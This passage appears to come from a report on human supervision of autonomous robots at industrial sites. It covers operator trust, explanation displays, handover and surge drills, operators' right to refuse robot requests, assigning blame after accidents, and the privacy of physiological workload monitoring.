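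Higher trust sometimes goes with better supervision. In Griffiths and colleagues' recent study, students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed when their trust was one point above their own average. In the group's earlier study, higher trust went with slower responses. The results may differ because trust helps when it reflects a better understanding of when the software fails, but does harm when it replaces checking. A trust questionnaire can't distinguish the two, so a site would do better to ask operators to predict which situations a robot will handle badly.

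### When showing the reasons helps

One way to improve that understanding is to show what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared displays with more and less of this information. They sorted them by what the person had to do:

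| The person's task | Experiments | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the software's proposals | 6 | Better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, no added workload, mixed effect on speed |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, usually with no added workload |
| Only watch | 6 | Unclear |

Two experiments did find a higher workload, one where people had more text to read and one where they spent longer looking at the added symbols. The type of explanation also mattered. Operators in a nuclear control room reported better awareness when spoken messages included the reason equipment had failed, but messages about what had failed made no clear difference.

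In another experiment, software ran the start-up of a simulated nuclear plant, and extra screens showed what the software had done and was doing. Operators detected fewer plant problems with these screens than without them, perhaps because the screens drew their attention away from the plant. The reasons for a robot's behaviour should therefore appear where the operator is already looking, such as next to the robot on the map or beside the button for approving its request.

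Explanations can also make people check less. In one of the experiments, airline pilots verified the software's suggested diversions less often when they had more information about them. That saves time if the suggestions are good, but if a robot's map is wrong, an explanation based on it will be wrong too, and may be convincing. A request to pass an object should include the camera picture as well as the software's reasons, so that the operator can check those reasons independently.

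Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without professional experience of the task, and some had as few as ten participants. The review also left out trust as an outcome. Its findings support showing reasons to an operator who has to approve or intervene, but they don't show whether doing so will produce the right amount of trust.

### Training for changes and surges

Operators usually learn to drive a robot by remote control and to supervise it while it drives itself. They also need to practise the few seconds of switching between the two, when they have to find out where the robot is, what it was trying to do and whether the controls respond to them yet. Four sets of limits allow 12 different changes from one set to another. Practising each change in five two-minute drills would take two hours, which fits easily into an operator's first week.

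Some drills should come without warning, and in some the automation should fail without an alarm, as it did for the students in Griffiths and colleagues' study. Trainers can then time each takeover from the failure to the first correct action. Designers need this measurement too, because if most operators take 15 seconds, a robot that hands over control 5 seconds before it reaches the stairs will get there before most of them can respond correctly.

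Surges need separate practice because they involve more people. In an exercise, trainers could send 20 requests at once, take one operator away to deal with an injured colleague, and have someone play a fire officer who phones for information. During the San Francisco blackout, much of the trouble arose on the emergency hotline, which an exercise limited to the robots' requests would have missed. The team should practise pausing routine rounds early, calling in extra staff and deciding who answers the phone. On-call staff have to take part, since they will arrive in the middle of a situation they haven't followed.

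A site also needs enough people on duty or within reach to cover the peak, and it can't count someone as fully available just because their robots are working alone. When Small and colleagues' participants only had to watch the software close the valves, they still reported some workload, and this version came last in their combined rankings for enjoyment. Some felt they were wasting their time because they couldn't intervene. If tired operators are worse at catching failures, as Griffiths and colleagues' results suggest, a site should also arrange breaks during long emergencies, when managers are most tempted to cancel them.

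### The right to refuse a robot's request

The people who hid a valve from the camera had in effect invented a way to refuse, and a site should give operators a proper one. An operator may need to refuse at least three things: a proposed action, a question that can wait, and a request to take control of a robot before they are ready. A single "no" button doesn't distinguish between these refusals, so the robot may interpret "I can't deal with this now" as "this is unsafe" and learn never to suggest the action again.

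Refusing control needs the most care. A transfer should be complete only when the operator has accepted it, and until then the robot should hold a safe position or carry out its fallback. Chiou and colleagues propose a form of negotiation in which an operator can decline to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, but the software can insist if the situation is critical. Designers would have to define "critical" narrowly, because the operator would again face the conflict over the hazard sign if the software could insist whenever its own estimate of progress dropped.

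An operator's refusal of a robot's request can be dangerous, for example when the robot is blocking an escape route and only a person can move it. Such a request should go straight to a second operator or the shift leader, with the reason for the refusal. The robot shouldn't ask the same operator again every ten seconds until they give in.

Managers can also undermine operators' right to refuse a transfer without changing the software. If they rank operators by the number of requests answered per hour, they give operators a reason to approve requests without looking rather than refuse them. Refusals are more useful for evaluating the system than for evaluating operators. If operators refuse 30% of transfers at the stairs but almost none elsewhere, the robots are probably asking too late at the stairs.

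### Blame when software chose who was in charge

Suppose robot 7 injures someone at 14:10, and the log lists the operator as supervising it. The software had switched the robot to supervised operation two and a half minutes earlier, when five requests were waiting, and the operator may never have seen the change. If investigators look only at the log entry, they will blame the operator, who had little influence over what happened.

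Investigators can judge an operator more fairly by asking what the operator could have known and done in the time available. The log should therefore record what the screen showed, whether the operator accepted control, how many other requests were open, and when the danger first became visible. If control passed to the operator 4 seconds before the collision and drills show that people need 15, the handover came too late, regardless of what the screen showed. The engineers who set the timing and the managers who decided the staffing should be accountable for those decisions.

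Small and colleagues' plans could prevent some of these disputes, especially because operators would have to approve any revision before work resumes. But an agreement made in advance is fair only if the operator can do what it requires. For example, one person can't watch 20 videos at once during a leak, even if the agreement makes them responsible for all 20 robots.

None of this excuses an operator who accepts control and then walks away, or who approves a plan despite seeing a person in the robot's path. Operators may become careless if they know the software will always be blamed. The site can list in advance the failures it will treat as the operator's, and test the list in drills. If good operators regularly fail at an item, the engineers should be responsible for it instead. The site also has to check its internal rules against the law, which may make a supervisor responsible, as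 in Germany.

### Workload monitoring as surveillance

Operators might reasonably object to a system like SAHRTA, which records their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Such data could reveal an illness, a bad night's sleep or a quarrel with a colleague, and an employer who collects them for safety may later use them to decide on promotions or dismissals. Consent means little if operators could lose their jobs for refusing. The monitoring can also defeat its own purpose, because people who believe that a high workload reading makes them look weak will try to keep it low, for example by approving requests quickly to shorten the queue.

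Employers can reply that overload endangers people on the site and that operators benefit from the help. This justifies measuring workload, but not through the body. The number of waiting requests measures the work itself and needs no sensors. Operators can also press a button when they are overloaded. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that regular self-ratings are practical in real operations, but they also note concerns about whether wearable sensors reliably indicate a person's mental state, so an employer using them would be collecting very private data to get an uncertain estimate.

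If a site can show that sensors clearly outperform the queue count, it can still limit what it collects. SAHRTA bases its estimates on the last 30 seconds of signals, so software like this can work without an archive of heartbeats. It could process the signals at the operator's desk, pass on only "low", "normal" or "high", and delete the rest. Comparing workers with each other is also mostly unnecessary. In Griffiths and colleagues' combined results, a rise in workload above a student's own average predicted missed conflicts, but having a higher average than other students did not. For fatigue, differences between students mattered, but less than changes within the same student.

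Operators should be able to switch the workload sensors off without giving anyone, including their manager, a reason. The software would then treat the workload signal as missing and would not loosen any limit on that basis. The robots would ask more questions, but nobody would be less safe.

However, a record of overload can protect an operator from unfair blame after an accident. A record showing that the operator had five open requests and had not seen a change in the robot's autonomy level is usually enough, without any medical data. Using bodily signals to set robots' permissions would also make those signals part of a safety decision. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer might then have to make the data behind that decision available for a year. A site that wants to delete its operators' heart rates after 30 seconds should therefore not use them to set autonomy limits.
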